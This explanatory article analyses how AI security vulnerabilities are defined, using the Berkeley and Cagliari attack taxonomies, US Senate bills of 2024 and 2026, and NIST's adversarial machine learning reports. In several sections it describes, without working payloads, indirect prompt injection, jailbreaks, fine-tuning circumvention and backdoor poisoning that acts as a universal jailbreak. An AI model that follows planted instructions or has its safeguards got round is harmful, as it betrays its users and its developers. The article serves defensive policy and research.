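# Data poisoning, evasion, privacy and abuse attacks as categories of AI security vulnerability

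## What counts as a vulnerability, and how machine learning changes the question

AI security is the study of how outsiders can make an artificial intelligence system fail, leak information or work for them, and how to stop them. Lawmakers, standards bodies and researchers commonly sort these attacks into four categories. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes the data from which a system learns, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained system gets it wrong. In a privacy attack, the attacker extracts protected information from a system by interacting with it. In an abuse attack, the attacker repurposes a system by feeding it false material from a compromised source. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used "abuse" in this sense in its 2024 taxonomy, though many readers take the word to mean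 misuse.

Data poisoning, evasion, privacy and abuse are categories of attack, while a vulnerability is a property of the system under attack. The term "vulnerability" comes from ordinary software security, and the attack categories grew out of research in the 2000s on spam filters and network intrusion detection.

### An ordinary vulnerability

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts internet connections. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still there. The computer sends a short piece of data and states its length, and the other machine sends the data back. For a time, the code did not check the stated length against the actual length. Anyone who overstated the length got back their own data plus whatever lay next to it in the other machine's memory, up to 64 kilobytes. OpenSSL (2014) disclosed the flaw, known as Heartbleed, on 7 April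 2014. It credited Neel Mehta of Google Security with the discovery and Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller with the fix. It advised users to upgrade to version 1.0.1g or, if they could not do so immediately, to rebuild the library without the heartbeat.

The episode illustrates the basic terms. The weakness was code that acts on a length without checking it, a fault that occurs in many programs and is harmless in some of them. In OpenSSL it was also a vulnerability, because strangers could reach it over the network and use it to break the security of a particular system. The attack was sending the false length, and an exploit is the specific message or program that does so. MITRE (2009), the American non-profit that keeps a public list of weaknesses, called the difference between a weakness and a vulnerability "a deep philosophical question". Its short answer was that a weakness is a general type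 of developer error, whatever the context, and that the error can become a vulnerability once it is in deployed software where attackers can reach it.

Breaking a system's security means breaking at least one of three properties. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that the system does what it should, and availability means that it works when people need it. The Heartbleed bug, for example, was a failure of confidentiality.

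Three public registers keep track of such flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, CVE-2014-0160 in this case, so that everyone knows which one is meant. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is MITRE's list of general types of weakness, and *CWE List Version 4.20* has 944 of them. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, republishes the CVE entries with severity assessments and links to advice. NVD's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail* notes that people had used Heartbleed to read private encryption keys.

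Heartbleed is a clean example because the flaw can be located exactly. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* gives the files and line numbers where a check was missing (line 1462 of one file, line 2591 of another) and traces the consequences step by step. Without the check, the program accepted a length that did not match the data. This mismatch sent a pointer past the end of its object, so the program read memory it should not have read and exposed confidential information. Adding the check prevents this entire sequence.

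### A program without a faulty line

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as spam and wanted mail. A programmer can write its rules by hand. In machine learning a procedure called training works them out from examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set the process out formally. The training set S consists of inputs x, each with a label y that gives the right answer. A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label. Training then searches a family F of candidate functions for the one with the smallest total loss:

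$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i,\,y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i),\, y_i)$$

The selected function, f*, is the trained model, and deployment means using it on new inputs. Training and deployment can overlap. Some spam filters continue training on the mail they receive, which keeps them current but also gives a patient attacker more chances to influence them.

A language model comes from the same kind of process on a far larger scale. Training adjusts it to predict how text continues, using an enormous body of writing, and it generates text by making such predictions repeatedly. The prompt is the text the model receives to answer or continue. It may combine a developer's standing instructions, a user's question and a document that neither of them wrote in a single sequence of text.

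A simple trained spam filter gives every word a weight, high for words common in spam and low for words common in wanted mail, and blocks a message when the weights add up to too much. A spammer can get an advertisement through by padding it with innocent words, which lower the total. Yet the code that adds up the weights is correct, the training code minimised the loss as its programmers intended, and each weight fairly reflects the mail in the training set. An auditor could read every line of the program without finding anything equivalent to OpenSSL's missing check.

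Training a model makes sense only if future inputs resemble past ones, a condition statisticians call stationarity. An attacker with some control over the training data or later inputs can easily break this assumption. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) consider learning when the assumption is broken "the crux of the secure learning problem". They also report a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li. If a learner must keep its error rate below ε and an attacker has free control over a fraction β of the training examples, the attacker can in general make the learner fail whenever β is at least ε/(1+ε). For a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, that is about 9 per cent of the examples. The theorem describes the worst case in one theoretical model of learning, and many real systems fall outside that model, but within it the attack can succeed even if the code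 has no errors.

Machine learning also changes how flaws can be repaired. OpenSSL 1.0.1g fixed Heartbleed without removing anything useful, but no equivalent patch exists for a spam filter that learns its word weights. Biggio and Roli (2017) report in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, that researchers proposed countering padded spam by spreading the weights more evenly across words, so that a spammer would have to change more words. This makes the attack harder but not impossible. Barreno and colleagues also expect that a learning method hardened against the worst case will generally perform less well on average.

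Whether the filter has a vulnerability therefore depends on the definition used. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) quotes an older CVE wording that locates a vulnerability in "the computational logic (e.g., code)" and says the fix is typically a code change. Trained weights only loosely count as computational logic. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) has a broader definition, which covers exploitable weaknesses that harm one of the three security properties and also any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The

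second half matches the definition in *Vulnerability*, a guidance page from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. That page includes design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the possible causes. The definition of a weakness has also broadened. In 2009 MITRE referred to developer error, but its *CWE Glossary* now refers to a "condition", which doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* doesn't settle the question, since it lists more than a dozen definitions, from "an error, flaw, or mistake in computer software" to "the inability to withstand adversity".

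A learned model fits the broad definitions, but applying them requires knowing what the policy was. With OpenSSL the policy was obvious, because no operator wants strangers reading a server's memory. A spam filter lets some spam through every day with no attacker involved, and its maker never promised otherwise. Padded spam looks like a violation because somebody caused the error on purpose, but that describes the sender more than the filter. It is even harder to say what the policy forbids for a language model that will respond to almost any prompt.

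### Eight attacks on a spam filter

Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, avoided this difficulty by classifying attacks instead of flaws. Their scheme has three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack only probes the trained model or sends it carefully chosen inputs. The second is the property violated. An integrity attack gets something hostile past the classifier, while an availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users, usually because the classifier blocks harmless inputs. The third runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one particular input or victim, to indiscriminate ones, for which any member of a broad class will do. Two options on each axis give eight categories, and the 2010 paper includes a spam example for each.

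| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the filter to let one particular spam message through | Mis-train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train the filter to let through any one of many variants of a spam message | Mis-train the filter to block normal email in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Reword one chosen spam message until it passes | Flood one chosen person's inbox with replies to spam sent in that person's name |
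| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Try out many spam campaigns and use whichever passes | Flood any of several inboxes, for instance across an organisation |

In a causative integrity attack, the spammer prepares for a campaign by sending harmless messages that contain the words of the planned advertisement in a different order. A filter that looks at single words cannot distinguish these messages from the advertisement, so once it has trained on them it will let the advertisement through. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign starts. In the availability version, the attacker mixes everyday words into obvious spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as suspicious. Members of the group carried out attacks of this type on SpamBayes, a widely used filter.

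Barreno and colleagues give the influence axis a theoretical basis by describing each attack as a game in which the defender picks a learning method and the attacker picks data. In the exploratory game, the attacker controls only the inputs on which the model will be judged. In the causative game, the attacker also influences the model itself through its training data, so the defender has to protect the training stage too.

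The violation axis is less clear-cut. In the example at the bottom right of the table, the filter correctly delivers bounced messages and angry replies because they are not spam, but the victim still cannot find any real mail. The 2010 paper acknowledges that exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system are uncommon, and suggests that attackers probably have easier ways to cause an outage without touching the training data. The meaning of "availability" had also changed since 2006, when the group used it for attacks that caused so many errors of both kinds that the system became unusable.

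Both papers also deal with classifiers that separate hostile inputs from harmless ones. The 2010 paper covers only two classes and warns that extending its analysis of errors to more is not straightforward. A model that writes paragraphs has no obvious equivalent of a false alarm. The second axis also has no category for confidentiality, even though the 2006 paper mentions attacks that make a learner reveal its internal state. An attack that probes a filter only to learn its rules therefore fits on the first axis but not the second.

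### How the names settled

Biggio and Roli, of the University of Cagliari, filled that gap and gave the scheme its present vocabulary. They wrote that causative and exploratory attacks were "more commonly known as" poisoning and evasion, and they gave these existing terms fixed places on a chart. The chart divides attacks by what the attacker can manipulate, either training data or the inputs to a trained model, and by the attacker's goal, with privacy added to integrity and availability.

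Evasion occupies one cell, where altered inputs break integrity. Poisoning occupies two, because corrupted training data can either create a weakness that a later intrusion exploits or ruin the model's accuracy for everyone. The privacy column holds model extraction, or copying a model by querying it, and model inversion, or reconstructing sensitive data such as a face from a model's responses. The two blank cells are training data with privacy and altered inputs with availability, the second of which is the cell for which the Berkeley group had struggled to find an example.

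The new terms on this chart don't correspond exactly to the old ones. Model extraction leaves training untouched, which makes it exploratory in the Berkeley sense, but nobody would call it evasion. The meaning of poisoning had also begun to broaden. Biggio and Roli apply the term to backdoors, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. They include cases where the attacker tampers with a finished model and publishes it for others to build on, which doesn't require touching the original training data.

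The familiar names classify attacks by different principles. "Poisoning" indicates roughly when the attacker intervened but not what broke, while "privacy" indicates what broke but not when. "Evasion" indicates both, and "abuse", a later addition, describes what the attacker wanted. None of them identifies a flaw in the way that "missing bounds check" does, and a trained model may not always have such a flaw. Different people would also want different labels: a developer needs to know which stage to guard, the people in the training data care about what leaked, and an engineer repairing the system needs to know what to change.

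## The definition in the US Senate bills of 2024 and 2026

On 1 May 2024 Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced S. 4230, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have defined "artificial intelligence security vulnerability" in law and given two federal agencies duties that depended on the definition. On 21 July 2026 Warner introduced S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a longer bill with a revised definition. S. 4230 lapsed when its Congress ended, and S. 5061 had not moved beyond introduction by August 2026.

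### The 2024 definition

Under S. 4230, an AI security vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that a third party could exploit to subvert, without authorization, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, "including through techniques such as" data poisoning, evasion attacks, privacy-based attacks and abuse attacks. NIST used the same four names in its 2024 taxonomy, which the bill does not cite.

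The bill defines neither "weakness" nor "AI system". (S. 5061 takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 statute but also leaves "system" undefined.) A narrow reading would cover only the trained model, while a broad one would add its training data, the filters around it and the documents it searches. If a company trains a model on a public dataset without checking who can edit it, the fault is in the company's procedures, and only the broad reading clearly covers that fault.

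"Third party" is even harder to interpret, because the bill does not identify the other two parties. If they are the developer and the user, a stranger who hides instructions in a web page is a third party, but the user is not. If the phrase means anyone except the developer, the user is a third party too, which matters a great deal for jailbreaks. A developer's employee who tampers with a model is probably not a third party under either reading, even if an outsider could have exploited the same weakness. Other parts of S. 4230 don't clarify the term. One passage refers to "third-party models", meaning models that belong to commercial vendors and not to the government, and another to independent "third-party researchers".

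In the definition, "without authorization" qualifies "subvert", not "access". A website's owner has every right to edit it, and an AI company may later collect the page as training data. If the owner designed the edit to corrupt the model, the owner has subverted it without authorization, even without entering anyone else's computer. In computer crime, the phrase usually concerns access or damage to a machine. President Trump's executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses it that way in its list of crimes for the Attorney General to prioritise. Under that reading, much data poisoning and most evasion would fall outside the Senate definition. Warner and Tillis can hardly have intended this, since they named both. They did leave open whose authorization counts. For example, a developer might permit security testing that a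 hospital using the model would forbid.

The property at risk, such as integrity, must be a property of an AI system. If an attacker tricks an AI assistant into forwarding private emails, the secrets were in the mail system, so the case qualifies most easily as a failure of the assistant's integrity, because the assistant did something it should not have done. By contrast, the bill's definition of a security incident expressly includes harm to an "adjacent system".

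The definition identifies a weakness by the attacks that can exploit it, and its four examples are all attacks. It doesn't specify where in a system the weakness is. In OpenSSL, the weakness was a missing length check. A poisoned model could have several weaknesses, such as a data source that anyone can edit, a training method that lets a few examples have a large effect, or the lack of a test that would have caught the change. Any of these could satisfy the definition, and different people would have to fix each one.

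The words "such as" make the list open, so an unlisted attack still counts if it meets the rest of the definition. A listed attack counts only if it is a means of subverting confidentiality, integrity or availability, though an agency or court would treat the examples as good evidence of what the general words were meant to cover.

"Abuse attacks" was the weakest evidence of the four terms. A reader who didn't know NIST's special sense of "abuse" would take it to mean misuse, and the bill doesn't define it. In a press release from Congresswoman Deborah Ross's office, Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of the House version, described the threat as deliberate attempts to corrupt data, leak data and make systems malfunction. This fairly summarizes poisoning, privacy attacks and evasion, but nothing in it clearly corresponds to abuse.

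### The 2026 revision

Warner kept the core of the definition word for word in S. 5061 and changed only the examples.

| Example | S. 4230 (2024) | S. 5061 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes | Yes |
| Evasion attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy-based attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Abuse attacks | Yes | No |
| Model theft or extraction attacks | No | Yes |
| Attacks designed to circumvent or degrade safety, alignment or access control mechanisms | No | Yes |
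| Adversarial machine learning attacks described in NIST AI 100-2e2025 or its successor | No | Yes |

Model extraction could already have been covered by "privacy-based attacks" or the general protection of confidentiality, but naming it removes the doubt. It also fits the rest of the 2026 bill, which has provisions on foreign governments and companies that extract a model's technical capabilities to build their own. "Theft" fits the definition less clearly, because someone who copies the file containing a model's parameters from a badly protected server exploits a weakness in the server, which is a weakness "in an AI system" only if the system includes the server.

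The example about safety, alignment and access controls makes the largest difference. Access controls, a traditional concern of security, determine who may use a system, while safety and alignment mechanisms govern what a model will do for people already allowed to use it. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output its developer has restricted, attacks the safety and alignment mechanisms and may do so without exposing secrets or disrupting the service. Under the 2024 wording, a jailbreak qualified only on a broad reading of "integrity", perhaps supported by the everyday meaning of "abuse". The 2026 wording describes it almost exactly, although the attacker must still be a third party. According to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation, Workers* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), another bill in Warner's legislative package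 would prohibit software designed to circumvent AI safety controls.

Through its reference to NIST, the bill still covers much of what "abuse" covered, though it no longer uses the word. NIST's 2025 edition has a category called misuse enablement, which means getting around technical restrictions on how a generative model may be used. This is close to what many readers thought "abuse" meant in 2024, and it overlaps with the bill's example about safety mechanisms. What NIST itself had called abuse appears in the 2025 edition mainly as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Since the 2025 edition also covers poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks, the bill's examples overlap heavily and do not amount to a classification. The words "or successor publication" would also let NIST change the examples by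 issuing a new edition, without a vote in Congress.

Elsewhere, S. 5061 does name misuse of the system among the causes that NIST would have to identify when recording an incident in a proposed public database.

### Security incidents and safety incidents

Both bills define two kinds of incident, and an event can qualify as either without causing harm. In S. 4230, an event is a security incident if it increases the risk that a system's operation lets a third party extract information about the system's behaviour or characteristics. An event is also a security incident if it increases a third party's ability to manipulate the system to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or an adjacent one. A safety incident is an event that increases the risk that a system will cause physical or psychological harm, or will lead to a state that endangers human life, health,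 property or the environment.

Taken literally, this wording would make releasing a chatbot to the public a security incident, because anyone who asks it questions learns something about its behaviour. Publishing a paper on a new attack that nobody had used would also be a security incident. S. 5061 narrows both definitions by requiring that the event "materially increases" the risk or the ability to manipulate, and it counts extraction only when both the extraction and the party doing it are unauthorized.

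Under the 2024 bill, NIST would have decided whether a reported incident presented a "material" risk before adding it to the database. In the 2026 bill, Warner moved this test into the definition. NIST would then have 180 days to publish non-binding guidance, with examples, on when an increase is material.

The 2026 bill also drops "third party" from the definition of a security incident but keeps it in the definition of a security vulnerability. An employee who manipulates a model could therefore cause a security incident without, on most readings, exploiting a security vulnerability. The bill removes the clause on physical and psychological harm from the safety definition. Physical harm is still covered as a danger to life or health. Psychological harm may be covered by "health", but someone reporting a chatbot that had deepened a user's distress would now have to argue that it is.

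Both bills direct NIST to set up reporting that distinguishes security incidents from safety incidents. They give no reason, but the definitions suggest one. Security incidents concern what someone can extract or manipulate, while safety incidents concern danger from any cause. A self-driving car that misreads a snow-covered stop sign has a safety problem. If a stranger put stickers on the sign to fool the car, it has a security problem as well. A rival who copies the car's vision model causes a security problem but puts nobody in danger. Counting all three together would make it hard to see how many called for a defence against attackers.

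The 2026 bill would require NIST to consult the developer or provider before publishing a safety incident, but it creates no equivalent duty for security incidents. This is surprising because security researchers customarily warn a product's maker before publishing.

Neither bill defines an AI *safety* vulnerability, so the bills' rules on vulnerabilities cover a weakness that nobody has yet exploited only if it counts as a security weakness. This makes the new example about safety and alignment mechanisms more important than its place in a list of illustrations suggests.

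### What depends on the definition

Under S. 4230, NIST would have had 180 days to start adapting the National Vulnerability Database to include AI security vulnerabilities "to the greatest extent practicable". It would also have had to identify any characteristics that made these vulnerabilities unsuitable for the database and develop other procedures for them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the CVE Program, would have had the same two duties for CVE. The agencies' workload would have depended on the definition. If it included jailbreaks, they would have had to either find a way to record them or explain why they couldn't.

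In a summary of the bill, also titled *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, Warner and Tillis drew on NIST's guide to managing AI risk. They noted that AI systems are more opaque than ordinary software, that their problems are harder to reproduce, and that their failures are harder to predict. The sponsors expected these differences to make some existing practices unsuitable, and they wanted alternatives in those cases. The bill also ordered a review of the voluntary standards for reporting vulnerabilities, which could have led to changes in the government's own reporting rules.

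S. 5061 keeps these duties and also addresses the growing number of ordinary software flaws that AI systems find. Under the bill, NIST would write a plan to reform the database in response, including advice on which flaws to fix first, and develop a process that uses AI to describe the entries. The bill keeps these "vulnerabilities in information systems identified by artificial intelligence systems" separate from AI security vulnerabilities. For example, a missing length check in a router is an ordinary flaw even if an AI model discovers it, while a way to disguise hostile traffic from the router's trained classifier is a flaw in the AI, even if a person discovers it. A flaw that one AI finds in another belongs to both groups. The announcement from Warner's office obscures the distinction by referring simply to "AI-related cybersecurity vulnerabilities".

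The definition also affects what the government may keep secret. When a federal agency learns of a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, it can tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for intelligence work. Agencies weigh that choice together in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a policy dated 15 November 2017. S. 5061 would give them 90 days to evaluate whether the process can handle AI security vulnerabilities and to report to Congress. The report would have to address whether reviewing such flaws would mean sending vendors an "unduly large volume" of notices. If the process proved inadequate and the flaws raised public-interest questions that merited review, the agencies would have 30 days to create another process.

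A broad definition has drawbacks as well as benefits here. Suppose an intelligence agency knows a prompt that disables a widely used model's safeguards. The agency may have to justify keeping the prompt secret if it counts as a vulnerability, but otherwise can do so without any review. However, people can often reword a successful jailbreak in many ways, so near-duplicates could fill up a process built for individual software bugs. Warner's request for an estimate of the volume suggests that the drafters saw this problem.

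The bill requests a separate report from the Director of National Intelligence on flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Among other things, the report would cover whether faster discovery by outside attackers changes the case for disclosing them. A secret flaw is worth less to an intelligence agency if an adversary's AI is likely to find it within weeks.

### Status and the AI Security Center

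BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, records no action on S. 4230 after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Representatives Deborah Ross of North Carolina and Don Beyer of Virginia introduced the House companion, H.R. 9737, which went to four committees. The last recorded action on it was its referral to a cybersecurity subcommittee on 20 September 2024. S. 5061 had no cosponsors when AIP's FYI, a science policy news service, listed it in August 2026. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the law firm King & Spalding (2026) thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session.

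S. 4230 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) to give researchers a test-bed, promote secure use of AI in national security, and develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence". That term covered techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning to manipulate it, to subvert its security. Congress provided for the Center in a different law, section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which is part of Public Law 118-159. S. 5061 would add a test-bed to that section, which indicates that the enacted version did not include one.

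The 2026 bill would also give the Center much more power. Developers of the most capable models would have to give it access to those models, including their parameters, at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. As King & Spalding point out, the NSA could only offer guidance and could not block a release or order a developer to fix what it found.

### Other federal definitions

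The executive order of June 2026, which is in force, is about flaws that AI can help find. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities" and distributing patches, but does not define a vulnerability in an AI system.

Several House texts from 2026 use the idea of an AI vulnerability without defining it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, defines "adversarial robustness" as a model's ability to withstand exploitation of an "AI system vulnerability", but doesn't define the latter term. It also lists data poisoning among "vulnerabilities and attacks", merging two ideas that the Senate definition words separately. An *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would set up a federal centre for AI security, lists seven threats, including jailbreaks, prompt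 injection and model extraction, but not poisoning or evasion. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) doesn't define a vulnerability either, and it classes the theft of a model's parameters as a "critical safety incident", whereas Warner's bills would treat it as a security matter.

Ross has proposed two alternatives to the Senate definition. She introduced the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) in September 2024, the month her companion to S. 4230 went to committee. It defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness in an AI system, or in its security procedures, internal controls or implementation, that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger. The wording closely follows a standard NIST definition for ordinary information systems. A threat source can be a deliberate attack or a situation that triggers the weakness by accident, so the definition doesn't require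 a third party. It also doesn't list any attacks. It would clearly cover the company that failed to check its training data. The bill has advanced further than either Senate bill, clearing a House committee on 25 September 2024, as CyberScoop reported in *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024).

By June 2026 Ross had adopted a broader term, "artificial intelligence flaw". Her *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines it as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist without malicious intent or harm. The definition extends the CVE Program's test of an "explicit or implicit security policy" to safety, so one term covers the security and safety problems that Warner separates. The amendment does not define "vulnerabilities"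 or "misuse", but directs NIST to develop common definitions of both with industry, researchers and other agencies.

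## The NIST taxonomy and its change from abuse to misuse

The four kinds of attack that S. 4230 names appear together in a NIST report published four months before the bill. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on attacks that exploit the way a system learns from data, and proposes standard names for them. Apostol Vassilev is a computer scientist at NIST, and Alina Oprea is a professor at Northeastern University. An earlier draft under the same title (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) had replaced a NIST draft from 2019. The March 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) restructured the part on generative AI, added an index of attacks and replaced the category of abuse with misuse enablement. Both editions are numbered AI 100-2 and are voluntary guidance, although S. 5061 would write the 2025 edition into a statutory definition.

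### The five dimensions

NIST classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker intervenes (training or deployment), and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A predictive system, such as a spam filter, assigns its input to a class or estimates a number, while a generative system produces text, images or other content. NIST describes the attacker's goal as breaking a system's availability, integrity or privacy. Generative systems have a fourth goal, which changed from abuse to misuse between editions.

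Capabilities are what an attacker can control or reach. For predictive systems, NIST lists control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs to the deployed model, as well as the ability to query the model. A sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction: the attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels. For generative systems, NIST adds "resource control", the ability to edit documents or web pages that the model reads while it works.

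A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and uses it as any customer would, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Knowing a system doesn't give an attacker control over it. For instance, anyone can read a model's parameters if its developer has published them, but that doesn't let them change a bank's running copy.

The table shows where NIST places three attacks on predictive systems.

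| | Evasion | Backdoor poisoning | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | Plants hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off | Works out whether a given record was in the training data |
| Stage | Deployment | Training, then deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity | Integrity | Privacy |
| Capability | Control of inputs, or queries alone | Control of training data and of inputs | Queries |

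According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor poisoning attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. The word "poisoning" draws attention to the training data, but a defender who misses the poisoned examples may still be able to catch the trigger when someone uses it. The report includes this among the proposed defences.

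In a white-box evasion attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which small change to an image will alter the answer. A black-box attacker has to find the change by querying the model or by developing the attack on another model. NIST lists black-box evasion separately and regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind, with white-box attacks serving mainly to test a system against the worst case.

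NIST also puts energy-latency attacks in one of the blank cells in Biggio and Roli's chart, the one for altered inputs that damage availability. These attacks use inputs that make a model consume far more time and electricity than usual, and an attacker only needs to be able to send queries.

NIST's definition of availability has changed, much as the Berkeley group's did between 2006 and 2010. In the 2024 edition, an availability attack degrades a model's overall performance, while in the 2025 edition it disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to the system. The 2025 edition still classifies poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy as an availability attack, even though users can still access a spam filter that has been ruined this way.

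### What "abuse" meant in 2024

Near the start of the 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues list the main types of attack as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse, with abuse applying only to generative AI. The top level of their taxonomy instead sorts attacks by goal into availability, integrity, privacy and abuse. Evasion and poisoning are techniques for achieving those goals, so the list mixes two techniques with two goals and omits availability and integrity.

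In its announcement of 4 January 2024, NIST defined abuse attacks as the insertion of incorrect information into a source, such as a web page or online document, "that an AI then absorbs". The source is "legitimate but compromised", and the attacker aims to repurpose the system. NIST contrasted these attacks with poisoning, which it said occurs during training. "Absorbs" therefore presumably means that a deployed system reads the page, though the word could equally describe training on it.

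The report's own definition is much wider. Abuse occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". The definition doesn't mention false information or a compromised source, and its examples are promoting hate speech, generating media that incites violence, and creating text, images or code for cyberattacks. A user could do all of this by typing requests. The section on direct prompt injection, where a user enters text meant to alter a model's behaviour, lists abuse as one possible purpose and calls an injection for that purpose a jailbreak.

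A later section, on abuse "by way of indirect prompt injection", comes closest to the announcement. In these attacks, planted text makes the model recommend a fraudulent website, spread malware or give a false answer. In one experiment, researchers got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The section still differs from the announcement because the attacker usually plants an instruction rather than a false fact. The same edition also puts false summaries of documents under both integrity and abuse, so the boundary between those two goals was unclear.

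In 2024, NIST's report used "abuse" both for a user who turns a model to harmful ends and for an outsider who turns a model against its user. Its glossary does not define the word. The announcement gave only the second meaning, although much of the report supports reading "abuse" as misuse.

### Misuse enablement in 2025

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues define misuse enablement as deliberately circumventing technical restrictions that a generative system's owner has placed on its use. These restrictions include the developer's standing instructions and training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Attackers usually get around them with a jailbreak, but they can also use fine-tuning circumvention, which means training the model further until it stops refusing. Anyone with the model's parameters can do this, and sometimes so can customers of a provider that offers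 fine-tuning as a service.

Misuse enablement differs from the announcement's version of abuse in attacker, victim and method. In the announcement, the attacker is an outsider who can edit something the system reads, and the first victim is usually the person relying on the system. With misuse enablement, the attacker is typically the user, and the people at risk are others, such as the targets of a phishing campaign. The user prompts or retrains the model directly, without needing to plant anything in a source.

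NIST draws a similar line between direct and indirect prompt injection. The system's primary user carries out direct injection, while "a third party" carries out indirect injection, often harming the primary user. This use of "third party" is clearer than the Senate bills' and would exclude a user who jailbreaks a chatbot.

The new category is also narrower than the part of the old one that dealt with misuse. Someone who gets hate speech from an unrestricted model has arguably committed abuse under the 2024 definition, since the report gives that example. The 2025 definition doesn't cover this case because there are no restrictions to circumvent. However, a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to discuss a competitor, against the owner's instructions, could meet the 2025 definition without harming anyone.

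NIST explains that people use much the same techniques to get around restrictions whatever the restrictions are for, so it can classify the techniques without specifying kinds of misuse. This seems sensible for a technical body, because it avoids having to rule on which content is harmful. The drawback is that the same prompt can count as an attack on one model but not on another, depending on what each model's owner decided to restrict.

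Most of what the announcement called abuse now falls under integrity. The 2024 edition said indirect prompt injection could serve all four goals, and the 2025 edition says "at least three", namely availability, integrity and privacy. Fraudulent recommendations, links to malware and emails that instruct a model to send more such emails are now integrity attacks.

Attacks formerly classed as abuse fit easily under integrity violations, which the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy defines as forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. Read literally, the definition would also cover most jailbreaks, since refusing certain requests is one of the system's intended objectives. NIST keeps misuse separate because developers' attempts to prevent it have given attackers a new target.

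### One technique under several goals

The 2025 index gives attacks codes that begin with NISTAML, for NIST and adversarial machine learning. In a presentation on the new edition, Vassilev said the benefits included precise references to attacks and defences, and help for companies building products that check compliance. The index groups attacks by goal, and several techniques appear under more than one goal. Four of the entries for generative systems follow.

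| Technique | Code | Availability | Integrity | Privacy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Vassilev and colleagues say the repetition occurs because attackers can use the same technique for different goals. An attacker who can get text into a model's input might tell it to work through a long, pointless task, misuse a tool it controls, reveal its confidential instructions or stop refusing requests. Each attack violates a different property, but all four require the same access.

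The overlap is therefore deliberate, but NIST recorded it inconsistently. Prompt injection has the same code under four goals, while model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself and not just its data, has three codes: .011 under availability, .026 under integrity and .051 under a fifth heading, supply chain attacks. A supply chain is a route into a system, not a goal. The report's text also uses two codes, .016 and .017, that are missing from the index.

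The index lists only prompt injection under misuse, while a diagram in the same edition lists indirect prompt injection, data poisoning and backdoor poisoning. The diagram is surely right about backdoors, because the report describes poisoned training data that makes a chosen word or phrase work as a universal jailbreak.

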